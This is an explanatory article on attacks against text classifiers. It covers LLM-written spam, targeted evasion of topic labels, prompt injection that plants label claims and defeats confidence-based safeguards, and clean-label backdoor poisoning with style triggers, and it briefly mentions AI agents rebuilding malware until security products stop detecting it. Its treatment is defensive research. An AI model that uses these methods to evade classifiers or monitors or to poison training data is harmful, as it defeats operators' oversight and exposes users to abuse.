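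The bot sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a general outline of the message and text from the target's website. The model returned an advertisement with a short description of that business, so each site got a different message that seemed to come from someone who had looked at the site. The full logs contain more than 420,000 sites. The January 2025 logs list over 80,000 as successfully spammed and about 11,000 as failures.

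The archives and logs are direct evidence of the bot's scale and of how it produced its messages. SentinelLABS infers that the variety helped the messages get past spam filters, writing that LLM-generated content "likely helps". The inference is reasonable, since a fixed template is easy to block. But SentinelLABS doesn't compare the varied messages with identical ones, or report how many of the 80,000 sites had a filter that examined the text.

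The bot also had ways around CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep automated programs out) and network blocks, and it kept changing the web domain it advertised. Any of these could explain much of its success. The archives also do not show the bot revising a message after a filter rejected it, so AkiraBot is an example of message variation rather than targeted evasion.

Every message still had to include a domain where the reader could buy the service. SentinelLABS considers these domains the easiest thing to block, since the wording no longer has a fixed pattern. OpenAI disabled the account key the bot used.

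### What attackers use LLMs for

By April 2025, LLMs were writing at least 51% of spam, according to a study covered in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the e-mail security company Barracuda, estimated the share by running programs that recognise machine-written text on hundreds of thousands of malicious e-mails. They first calibrated the programs on mail sent before ChatGPT existed. Barracuda had detected all of these malicious e-mails, so the study can't show how many LLM-written messages got past its filters.

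The study's evidence on attackers' motives is ambiguous. Its lead author, Wei Hao, told TechRepublic that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors. In a statement from Columbia Engineering, Hao instead stressed better writing and said attackers had not changed their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) says attackers "appear" to be testing which wordings get past defences and attract more clicks. It shows two spam e-mails that look like versions of the same text, which could come from such a test or from a spammer who only wanted every copy to be different.

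AI companies can see what their users ask for, and their reports mostly describe attackers trying to persuade people. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes recruitment scammers who used Claude to make their clumsy English read like a native speaker's. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to invent personas and to write and translate messages to victims. It doesn't mention filters. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports productivity gains in deceiving people, researching targets and developing malware. The May edition describes a move to "industrial-scale" use, which refers to volume.

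Attackers have good reason to prioritize persuading the reader. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) found that e-mails tailored to each recipient by an LLM got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing e-mails. The gain was similar whether a person or an LLM had written the generic e-mails, so it came from the personal details rather than fluent prose.

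A few cases come closer to evasion. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers an operation it calls "Trolling Stone", which posted comments defending an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. In some prompts, the users asked for text that would meet Meta's guidelines. This is the clearest sign in these reports of someone using an LLM to write with a platform's moderation in mind. But the users asked the model to follow published rules, and a comment that follows them is not evasion.

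Another operation in the same report, "No Bell", asked for articles without long dashes and in the style of a human journalist, to hide that a machine had written them rather than to hide abuse. A third, "Fish Food", had ChatGPT write seven posts at once, and six appeared on X under different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, a difference OpenAI attributes to the accounts' follower numbers. Varied wording probably helped the accounts look independent, but OpenAI gives no evidence that it affected a classifier.

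The clearest case of an attacker using feedback involves computer code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until they didn't. The same loop of testing and revision works best in experiments on text, and this case shows that attackers will automate it when they can get the feedback. A spammer can get it from a private copy of SpamAssassin, but someone posting on a social platform usually can't run the platform's classifier themselves.

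There is very little public evidence about abuse classifiers on social platforms. OpenAI doesn't say whether Meta had blocked earlier versions of the Trolling Stone comments, or how Meta's classifiers treated the posted ones. The 5,002 Chinese posts behind EvoHarmBench got past real moderation, but the way they were collected doesn't show that an LLM had reworded them. In another case from the February report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement said that platforms had removed almost 200 of an operation's accounts within days. This suggests that moderation worked, but it doesn't show whether the platforms reacted to the text or to the accounts.

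Documenting this kind of attack takes two sets of records, which different companies usually hold. The AI company has the request for a rewrite, and the platform has its classifier's label for the result. Companies share leads. For example, OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a tip from Meta. But an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no requests in an AI company's records. The Chinese operation mentioned using DeepSeek and Qwen this way in its own status reports.

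## Topic labels and attacks that aim at a chosen label

Spammers and harassers attack a classifier to get rid of a label. Topic labels seldom imply wrongdoing, so a sender who attacks one usually wants the treatment given to another topic. Suppose a platform sends health posts to reviewers with medical training, shows sports posts to people who follow sport, ranks celebrity stories low, and makes political advertisers prove who they are. The seller of a useless remedy gains if the post goes to reviewers who check only for insults. A political campaign gains if the classifier labels its advertisement as business, because the campaign then avoids the identity check. A gossip site gains readers if the classifier labels its stories as world news.

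The campaign can use any label except politics, while the gossip site needs one specific label. A success rate measured for senders like the campaign is therefore of little use for estimating the gossip site's chances.

### Any wrong label, or one in particular

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the target label. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, define a success rate for each. For a set $D$ of attacked texts $x'$, with true label $y$ and target label $t$, the untargeted and targeted rates are

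$$\text{USR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y] \qquad \text{TSR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier assigns any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only when it assigns the wrong label the attacker chose. With two labels, such as "abusive" and "acceptable", there is only one wrong label, so the two success rates are equal. With more labels, the targeted rate can be much lower, but it can't be higher, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. If an attack on a classifier with four topics changes 60% of labels and the errors fall evenly on the three wrong topics, it produces any given wrong topic 20% of the time. With 14 topics, it would do so less than 5% of the time.

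An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can use them to move a text toward a chosen label. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) explains that a targeted search judges each change by how much it raises the target label's score, not by how much it lowers the true label's. An attacker who sees only the predicted label has to keep trying changes until the classifier returns the target label.

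Wang and colleagues measured both rates on two Chinese classifiers, one with 14 news topics and one with 11 categories of financial text. They compared their own method with an older one, HotFlip, which also replaces individual characters or words. The attacker had either full access to the classifier or a trained copy to practise on.

| Classifier and access | HotFlip: any wrong label | HotFlip: target label | SemAttack: any wrong label | SemAttack: target label |
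|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, full access | 81.4% | 40.4% | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| News, practice on a copy | 44.3% | 10.0% | 58.6% | 48.2% |
| Finance, full access | 95.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Finance, practice on a copy | 21.7% | 0.0% | 54.5% | 36.7% |

On the finance texts, HotFlip changed almost every label but never produced the target label. It may have failed partly because its designers built it for untargeted attacks and Wang and colleagues adapted it. SemAttack, which was designed for targeted attacks, can come close to its untargeted success rate, but it has to change more of the text. With full access on the news topics, it changed 15% of the text to get any wrong label and 26% to get the target label.

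The success rates for targeted attacks are also best cases, because Wang and colleagues chose the targets that gave the highest rates, "technology" for news and "bank" for finance. A sender who needs the label "sport" can't use "technology" instead, even though it is easier to reach.

### Whether rewording can move a topic

Topic classifiers are probably harder to evade by rewording than abuse classifiers. A faithful rewrite of an insult can replace most of the words that mark it as abuse, but a rewritten report of a football match must still include the teams and the score, which mark it as sport.

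The usual evidence that topic labels are harder to change than review labels comes from word-swapping attacks. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that replacing about 3% of the words changed the label of 96% to 99% of film reviews. On AG News, a public collection of short news items labelled world, sport, business or science and technology, the same attack replaced 15% to 16% of the words and changed 86% to 87% of labels. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) also describes reviews as generally easier to attack, because so few words need changing.

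The percentages exaggerate the difference because film reviews in that collection average about 227 words and news items 43. Both percentages come to roughly seven words per text. The success rate is still somewhat lower on news.

A comparison with shorter reviews is fairer. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked three classifiers by rewriting whole texts in styles such as song lyrics, poetry and tweets. They submitted one rewrite after another until the classifier made a mistake or they reached the query limit. The film-review sentences averaged 19 words and the news items 38.

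| Classifier | Film-review sentences (2 labels) | News topics (4 labels) | Hate speech (2 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 58% | 51% |
| ALBERT | 96% | 81% | 59% |
| DistilBERT | 96% | 90% | 31% |

News topics were harder to attack than film reviews on all three classifiers, even though the attacker had three wrong labels to hit instead of one. They were no harder to attack than hate speech. The three classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary news (91.0% to 91.3%), so accuracy again did not predict how vulnerable each was to rewriting.

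These rates are for untargeted attacks. If the errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong topics, a sender who needed a particular one would have succeeded with about 19% to 30% of articles. A targeted attacker could do better by continuing the attack after the first wrong label. An attacker who has also tampered with the training data can tie a writing style to a chosen topic, as You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) did with "world" in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*.

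The larger doubt is whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. When several rewrites fooled the classifier, Qi and colleagues chose the one closest to the original, but they set no minimum similarity. Their rewriter was built on GPT-2, a weak model by current standards, and it may well drop details such as the team names when it turns a match report into verse. Synonym attacks on the same news topics lost most of their success once Hauser and colleagues required replacement words to be closer to the originals.

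The nearest evidence for current LLMs concerns real-or-fake verdicts rather than topic labels. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) took 50 genuine entertainment articles, rewrote them in the style of harder news, and asked four LLMs whether each version was real or fake. The rewriting turned between 2% and 18% of the correct verdicts into wrong ones. GPT-5.2 was the least stable, calling 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake, although sober wording ought to make a true story more believable. These rates are rough because they come from only 50 articles, but they suggest that an unguided change of style seldom changes a verdict and may shift it in the wrong direction.

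It seems nobody has published a test in which a current LLM rewrites an article to get one chosen topic label and people check that it still reports the same facts. Such a test would be more informative than any of these tests.

### Borderline articles

Some articles have more than one reasonable topic. Suppose an investment fund buys a football club. The original report opens with what the sale means for the coach and the players. The rewrite keeps every fact but opens with the price, the debt and the shareholders, and the classifier's label changes from sport to business.

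It is hard to call this an evasion, because the shift of emphasis has made the article more of a business story, and a careful editor might now file it under business too. If so, the true label has changed and the classifier is right. Still, the sender has obtained the desired label without losing any meaning or deceiving anyone. The weakness is in a rule that treats two labels differently when an article could fairly carry either. An operator can remove most of the sender's gain by letting articles carry both labels and applying the stricter treatment.

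Borderline articles may be common. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five systems, which agreed with the official AG News label on only 82% to 88% of unaltered articles. Classifiers trained on AG News reach 91% to 95%. Modern LLMs surely understand a short news item as well as BERT does, so much of the gap probably reflects AG News's own conventions for separating topics.

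The overlap between topics also affects which target labels an attack can reach. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) reports that science and technology items moved easily to world or business, and sports items to world, while world items were hard to move to any other label. This fits the subject matter, since technology stories are often about companies and sports stories often name countries. The pattern is suggestive at best, because the method altered a numerical representation of each text and then turned it back into words without ensuring that the subject stayed the same.

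Whether the gossip site can succeed therefore depends on the story. A rewrite might get a story about a film star's lawsuit against a foreign government labelled as world news by changing the emphasis, but it would probably have to invent something to do the same for a story about the star's holiday.

### Prompt injection

If the classifier is an LLM, a sender who can't reword an article into another topic can try prompt injection, which leaves the article unchanged and adds text meant to sway the LLM. Against a topic classifier, the added text can simply be a statement that a particular label is correct. A word-count filter would only count the words in that statement, but an LLM can interpret it and may assign the label it names.

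The subject words that protect an article against rewording don't protect it here, because the attacker leaves them unchanged. The attack is also inherently targeted because the attacker names the desired label in the claim, so hitting a chosen label isn't necessarily harder with four topics than with two.

Resistance to injection attacks doesn't imply resistance to rewriting. *From Insight to Exploit* tested both on the same classification tasks. An existing injection attack changed at most 6% of GPT-4o's labels, while guided rewriting changed 25% to 97%. The injection attack changed 38% to 100% of Llama-3-70B's labels. The paper attributes the difference between the models to GPT-4o's training to prioritize the developer's instructions over other text. Such training doesn't help against a rewrite, because a rewrite contains no instruction to ignore.

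A person who sees an injected claim will usually recognise it as an attempt to influence the classifier, whereas a good rewrite looks like an ordinary article. Injection is therefore best suited to systems in which a program acts on the label before anyone reads the text.

### A safeguard that ranks well and stops little

In November 2026, Yao and colleagues tested three LLMs (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash) and two decision models (Microsoft-Decision-1 and TypeSafe's Jev 1.14). The systems assigned each AG News article to one of four topics and returned a probability for every topic. For each article, the researchers picked one of the three wrong topics at random as the target and added a claim that it was the correct label. They counted a success only if the system returned the target, and they excluded articles that the system had given that label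 without the claim.

The study's main question was whether a safeguard could catch these attacks by watching the system's confidence. If $p_{\max}$ is the highest of the four probabilities, the safeguard raises an alarm and sends the article to a person when

$$1 - p_{\max} > \tau$$

The operator sets the threshold $\tau$ so that about 5% of normal articles raise an alarm. The idea is sensible because a tennis article with a claim that it is world news contains conflicting evidence, which should lower a system's confidence when it outputs the claimed topic.

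It usually is. The standard measure of such a signal is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{attacked}} > s_{\text{normal}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{attacked}} = s_{\text{normal}})$$

Here $s$ is the suspicion score $1 - p_{\max}$. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In a preliminary test with fifteen different added texts, all five systems got 0.92 or 0.93.

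In GPT-6 Luna's results, the safeguard had an AUROC of 0.91 but missed most of the successful attacks. The plain claim moved 114 of 189 articles to the target label, and the safeguard raised an alarm on 38 of these. The other 76, or 40% of all the articles, got the attacker's label without an alarm. The safeguard also raised an alarm on 3.5% of normal articles, so it was not set too leniently by its own standard.

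An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 95 of 100 normal answers have a top probability above 0.9 and the other five are below 0.6. An operator who can tolerate five false alarms sets the cutoff at 0.6. If every attacked answer has a top probability of 0.7, the safeguard catches none of them, but the AUROC is still 0.95 because each one looks more suspicious than 95 of the 100 normal answers.

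AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would send half of normal articles to a reviewer. An operator has to choose one threshold, and only a narrow range keeps false alarms low. In the GPT-6 Luna test, the cutoff was a top probability of 0.62, and half of the attacked answers were above 0.68.

The figure of 76 missed out of 114 (67%) is also unstable, because the threshold was set on 100 normal articles and depends on the four or five least confident answers among them. In a larger test, with 500 articles for setting the threshold and 400 others for the attack, the safeguard missed 36% of GPT-6 Luna's wrong answers. When Yao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 of the 500 articles and reset the threshold, the missed share mostly ranged from 24% to 64%. Testing a safeguard on a small sample could therefore make it look much better or worse than it is.

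### When the claim sounds certain

The plain claim doesn't account for the safeguard. Yao and colleagues also tried a stronger version that presents the label as certain and requires no queries or knowledge of the threshold. The table gives results from the larger test as shares of all articles that the system hadn't already given the target label.

| System | Plain claim: moved to target | Plain claim: moved without an alarm | Stronger claim: moved to target | Stronger claim: moved without an alarm |
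|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 23% | 100% | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 31% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 16% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 1% | 75% | 58% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 7% | 16% | 10% |

On the three LLMs, the stronger claim moved almost every article to the chosen label and made the models confident in their wrong answers, with a typical top probability of 0.96 to 0.99 in the first test. The safeguard relies on this probability, which the attacker's text can raise. Doubling the tolerated false alarm rate to 10% barely helped, since the safeguard still missed 86% to 100% of these answers. Two other measures of confidence, the gap between the top two probabilities and the spread of all four, did little better.

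In this attack, one fixed text worked on nearly every article and on three LLMs from different companies, so limiting an attacker to a few queries offers no protection. Rewriting attacks on modern fact-checkers, by contrast, needed a separate search for each claim and failed on most claims even after ten tries.

The LLMs did at least as badly on a second task, labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The stronger claim changed every label, and the safeguard missed 98% to 100% of the changes. On GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash, confidence no longer distinguished attacked answers from the rest (AUROC 0.51). The plain claim changed 52% to 98% of labels in the first test, compared with 23% to 60% on news. With two labels, the attacker's chosen label has only one competitor, and a single sentence contains less evidence against a false claim than a news item does.

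Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Azizi and colleagues that found the same weakness. When an operator sent the 10% of a guard model's decisions with the lowest confidence for review, the share of attacks that got through fell only from 60% to 54%.

### What the decision models resisted

Injection can work on decision models even though they return only an answer from a fixed list, because the attacker's target is on that list. The two decision models in this study resisted the fixed claims better than the LLMs did. The plain claim almost never changed Microsoft-Decision-1's labels, and neither claim changed more than 16% of Jev's news labels. But the claims changed Jev's labels on 36% to 44% of film-review sentences, and the stronger claim changed three quarters of Microsoft-Decision-1's news labels.

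Wu and Lim (2026) found in *Decision Hijacking* that an earlier version of Jev was harder to manipulate. They had it choose the next action for a software assistant that had just read text containing an attacker's request. Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 of 510 cases (1.8%). Giving the attacker 24 more tries, with the probabilities visible, raised this only to 3.5%. Most successes came when the decision was already close or when the attacker's text made up most of the input. When neither was true, the attack worked in 1 of 468 cases. The second condition may explain Jev's trouble with film reviews, where the added claim can be longer than the review.

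Feedback helped the attacker much more in the study by Yao and colleagues. They used 20 practice articles to search for one text for each system, then tested that text on 110 other articles. The texts changed 95% of the labels on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 78% on Jev. Wu and Lim's attacker could vary only the material around a fixed request, whereas this search could also vary the claim itself. The tasks differed too, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a decision model's resistance to familiar attack texts is a poor predictor of its resistance to a text chosen for that model.

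### Second opinions, warnings and rules

Checking the label with a second LLM almost never helped. For every pairing of the three LLMs, the second chose the attacker's target label on 99% to 100% of the articles where the stronger claim had already misled the first. A second model helps when its errors are independent of the first's, but here both models received the same false claim. Asking the same LLM again, with the question reworded and the options reordered, failed every time for the same reason.

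Jev was a more useful second opinion because the claim seldom misled it. Raising an alarm whenever the two systems disagreed, combined with the confidence check, missed only 11% to 12% of the wrong answers from Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. This combination couldn't meet the 5% false alarm limit on GPT-6 Luna, because disagreement alone flagged 6% of normal articles.

Yao and colleagues then changed the instructions. One version added a brief warning that the article was untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions in it. Another put markers around the article and added explicit rules that everything between them was data to classify and that claims there about the topic did not count. The table shows how often the stronger claim still changed the label on 300 news articles.

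| System | No defence | Brief warning | Explicit rules | Where the rules stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 33% | After the question |
| GPT-6 Luna | not repeated | not repeated | 1% to 3% | System message |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 100% | 2% | System message |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | 2% | System message |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 76% | 0% | 0% | After the question |
| Jev 1.14 | 15% | 9% | 3% | After the question |

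The warning reduced the plain claim's success on the LLMs by 13 to 22 percentage points but barely reduced the stronger claim's. On Microsoft-Decision-1, the same warning stopped both claims completely, so a defence that works on one system may not work on another.

The explicit rules worked far better, especially in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions. When the rules came after the question, the stronger claim still changed a third of GPT-6 Luna's labels. When identical rules were in the system message, it changed 3%, or 1% if the message also described the model's task. OpenAI may have trained the model to give system messages priority, which would explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The rules lowered accuracy on normal articles by at most one percentage point.

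An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them to make the false claim appear to be outside the article. This moved 89% of labels on GPT-6 Luna when the rules came after the question, and 3% to 4% when the rules were in the system message. Three texts written to defeat the rules each moved at most 3 of 95 labels on Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

These are strong results for a defence that needs only a few lines of text, but the tests were narrow. Yao and colleagues compared positions on only one LLM and never tested the rules and the markers separately. They wrote the three counterattacks by hand, and an automated search might find stronger ones. All the defence tests used English news with four topics. The systems also run on their providers' servers, where an update can change how a model treats a system message even if the operator changes nothing.

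## Writing style as a hidden trigger in training data

An attacker who can add texts to a classifier's training data can choose in advance what kind of wording it will get wrong, while someone trying to evade a finished classifier has to discover or guess this. If all the training texts in some unusual style are labelled "acceptable", the classifier may learn to treat the style itself as a sign of acceptable text. The attacker can later have an LLM rewrite an abusive post in that style and expect the same label, without querying the classifier, seeing its scores or testing on a copy of it.

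### How a style becomes a shortcut

Planting such texts is a form of data poisoning, and the trigger is the feature that the poisoned classifier learns to associate with the target label. Researchers call this learned association a backdoor because the classifier behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) measures success as the share of test texts with other true labels that get the target label once the trigger is added. The attacker also wants accuracy on ordinary text to stay the same, since a drop would make the operator look for a cause.

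A naive Bayes filter shows how few texts this can take. Suppose the filter counts the style as one feature and learns from 3,000 abusive and 3,000 acceptable posts, none of them in that style. The attacker adds 58 acceptable posts that are. With one imaginary occurrence added to each count, a common way to avoid dividing by zero, the style gets a weight of

$$\ln\frac{59/3060}{1/3002} \approx 4.1$$

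in favour of "acceptable". That more than cancels a word twenty times as common in abuse, which has a weight of 3.0. Ten times as much clean data would leave the weight at 4.1, because the style would still appear in no abusive post. But if 1% of ordinary posts in both classes already used the style, the weight would be only about 1.0. The attacker needs a style that other people seldom use.

### Why correct labels help to hide the attack

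In a dirty-label attack, the planted texts carry false labels, such as an abusive post marked acceptable. A reviewer can see the mistake by reading the post, and a program can search for texts whose content doesn't fit their label. In clean-label poisoning, every planted text is correctly labelled. If a harmless post in antique English is labelled "harmless", neither the reviewer nor the program will find an error. The only thing wrong is a pattern across many texts, in which the style appears under one label and never under the other.

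Correct labels also make the attack harder to carry out, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of attack on text as underexplored. A friendly post about gardening already looks acceptable, so a classifier that learns from its errors has little reason to take notice of the style. Neural classifiers usually adjust their weights to reduce a loss $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability they give to the correct label. In the simplest classifier of this type, logistic regression, a training text in the trigger style pushes the style's weight $w$ by an amount proportional to

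$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 1 - p$$

The push is 0.01 if the classifier is already 99% sure of the correct label, but eighty times as strong, at 0.80, if it gives that label only a 20% chance. Harmless texts that a clean classifier would wrongly flag therefore make the strongest poison, because the style is the feature that best explains their label.

### LLMBkd

LLMBkd, an attack that You and colleagues published in 2023, planted training texts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in a chosen style, with content that matched the target label. GPT-3.5 then rewrote test texts with other labels in the same style, and the researchers checked whether the classifier would give them the target label. The classifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They tested the attack on four English datasets: film reviews, offensive tweets (HSOL), machine-written statements about minorities (ToxiGen), and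 AG News.

Qi and colleagues used writing style as a trigger in 2021, but their method needed a separate model trained on examples of each style, and they tried five styles. You and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead and tried 14 styles without training a model for any of them. Another earlier attack rewrites every planted sentence in the same grammatical pattern, and a cruder one inserts the same short sentence into each text.

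When 1% of the film-review training data was poisoned, LLMBkd in Biblical English succeeded on 92.0% of test texts, compared with 19.1% for the older style method in the same style. The grammatical-pattern trigger reached 26.6% and the inserted-sentence trigger 19.2%. You et al. then ranked the candidate texts with a clean classifier and planted the ones it rated least likely to have the target label, which made every method more effective.

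| Dataset | Texts planted at 1% | Target label | LLMBkd, Biblical style | Older method, same style | Grammatical pattern | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69 | Positive | 96.7% | 45.0% | 51.8% | 86.1% |
| HSOL | 58 | Non-toxic | 99.9% | 40.0% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| ToxiGen | 72 | Non-toxic | 99.0% | 79.1% | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| AG News | 1,080 | World | 99.9% | 80.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

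Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, except on ToxiGen, where it fell by about two points. Rewriting is also cheap. About 46,000 rewrites for HSOL cost around $18, so 58 would cost roughly two cents, though an attacker who wants to pick the strongest would need to generate more than 58.

When the attacker picks the hardest texts, LLMBkd no longer clearly beats the grammatical pattern or the inserted sentence on three of the four datasets. It has a clearer advantage in keeping labels correct. Five graduate students agreed with the intended sentiment of 98 out of 100 LLMBkd reviews in Biblical style, compared with 97 of 100 originals, 80 for the grammatical pattern and 78 for the older style method. Some of the older "clean-label" results therefore rest on texts with the wrong label.

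An LLM's default writing style can also be a trigger. When GPT-3.5 rewrote texts with no style specified, the attack still succeeded on 96% of news items and 85% of HSOL tweets, but on only 50% of ToxiGen texts, which an earlier GPT model had written. As training data include more machine-written text, this trigger should get weaker.

The abuse results need more caution than the topic results. The students checked only film reviews, so nobody confirmed that the abusive test posts were still abusive after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them, and LLMs often soften such text. The rewrites also differed greatly from the originals, with an average embedding similarity of 0.08 on HSOL, against 0.67 for the older style method. This matters for the post that the attacker later wants to publish, which has a message to preserve, unlike the planted texts. You et al. warn that HSOL consists largely of open profanity,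 so almost any rephrasing that hides the swear words may evade the classifier. Some of the 99.9% would probably have evaded it without any poison, and a fair test would run the same rewrites through an unpoisoned classifier.

### Choosing the hardest texts

Kirci and Gursoy tested more widely whether choosing hard texts makes the attack more successful, using four kinds of trigger, three datasets and four classifiers, with 2% of the training data poisoned. Planting randomly chosen texts gave an average success rate of 42.2%. Planting the texts that a clean classifier rated least likely to have the target label raised it to 67.7%.

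The gain is real but somewhat overstated. In six of the 48 random-selection tests, the attack succeeded on none of the texts, and accuracy on ordinary text was either 49.9% or 86.0%. The classifier had apparently failed to train and gave every text the same label. Without those six combinations, the averages are 48% and 68%.

The older Biblical-style trigger stayed weak on short texts. Even with the hardest texts, it succeeded on 21% of the hate-speech test set with BERT and 11% with RoBERTa, compared with 99% and 95% on long film reviews. Style has more room to show in a long review, and 2% of the review dataset is 450 texts, compared with 154 for the hate-speech dataset.

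An attacker doesn't need the operator's own classifier to choose which texts to poison, because texts chosen with one transformer also work well as poison against another. But Kirci and Gursoy do assume that the attacker can read the whole training set, which anyone can do if the dataset is public. An attacker without access to a platform's private collection of labelled posts would have to choose texts using a similar public collection.

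### Whether people notice the style

An unusual style could reveal the attack to a person who reads the training data. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) therefore uses a single feature of a style, such as a degree of formality, as the trigger instead of the whole style. Seven students looked at pages that mixed ten planted reviews with ten ordinary ones and picked out those that seemed not to belong. The table also includes CUBE, a defence that groups training texts by the classifier's internal representation of them and removes the outliers. All the figures are for film reviews, with 5% of the training texts (346) being poison written by Llama 3.

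| Trigger | Success without a defence | Planted texts that people missed | Success after CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 99.6% | 36% | 6% |
| One feature of Biblical style | 99.7% | 45% | 44% |
| Tweet style | 95.9% | 54% | 0% |
| One feature of tweet style | 97.3% | 64% | 39% |
| Plain rewriting | 10.9% | 94% | 4% |
| One feature of plain rewriting | 83.3% | 76% | 20% |

CUBE had more trouble removing each of the three single features than the full style or plain rewriting it came from, and attacks using the single features succeeded at least as often. People also found the features of Biblical and tweet style harder to spot than the full styles. The feature of plain rewriting was easier to spot than plain rewriting itself, which people almost never noticed but which hardly works as a trigger. Real reviewers would probably miss more than these students did, because the students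 knew what to look for and half the texts on each page were planted.

Reviewers may be able to stop a poisoning attack without finding every planted text. If an attacker plants 69 reviews in Biblical style and reviewers catch 64% of them, about 25 remain, which may be too few for the classifier to learn the style. This only works if someone reads the whole training set carefully. You et al. (2023) first tried to have their texts checked by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but the workers agreed with the official label on only 103 of 199 unaltered reviews. Reviewers that unreliable would miss even dirty-label poison, in which the planted texts have wrong labels.

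Choosing the texts that are hardest for a clean classifier can unintentionally turn a clean-label attack into a dirty-label one, because a rewrite may be hard to classify when the rewriting has reversed its meaning. In the 2025 tests, people agreed with the label on only 18% of a small sample for the grammatical pattern. The single-feature versions mostly avoided this problem, with agreement of 93% to 100%.

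### How many texts an attacker needs

The LLMBkd attack worked with between 58 and 108 poisoned texts on training sets that differ in size by a factor of almost 19. On AG News, the largest, 108 poisoned texts among 108,000 (0.1%) gave a success rate of 98.7%, and 58 to 72 were enough on the three smaller datasets. These results don't fit the idea that a larger training set is safer, which researchers can suggest by reporting poison as a percentage, as they usually do. You et al. didn't look for the smallest number that works, so the true minimum could be lower in each case.

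Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that the number of poisoned texts matters more than their share of the training data, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained LLMs of four sizes from scratch and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned texts was also the main factor when they fine-tuned an already trained model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

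The number of planted examples needed to create a backdoor varies with the task. In *SilentCall* (2026), which concerns backdoors that make software agents take hidden actions, none of 161 training runs on a small LLM produced a reliable backdoor with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single planted example can be enough for some simple classifiers under stated conditions. The proof concerns points in a numerical input space, so it doesn't show that one fluent, correctly labelled text could do the same.

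None of these three studies used a clean-label style trigger, and a style may follow the rule less closely than a fixed phrase does. Clean data usually includes some text in the trigger style, whereas a secret phrase is absent however much clean data there is. In the naive Bayes example, if 1% of ordinary posts use the style, ten times as much clean data cuts the style's weight from about 1.0 to 0.2. A large and varied training set should therefore give some protection against triggers that resemble the way real people write.

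### Style triggers in newer models

Style also works as a trigger when the classifier is a fine-tuned LLM. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used emotional tone as the trigger. They planted 810 texts in AG News and 55 in a dataset of questions sorted by type, and reported success rates above 98.25% on four LLMs with about seven billion parameters.

This was a dirty-label attack, in which the data supplier also set the labels, so it doesn't show that correctly labelled texts would work as well. Emotional tone would also be a poor trigger on a social platform, because angry posts are more common than angry news items. Ordinary angry users would set off the backdoor by accident and give the operator a reason to investigate.

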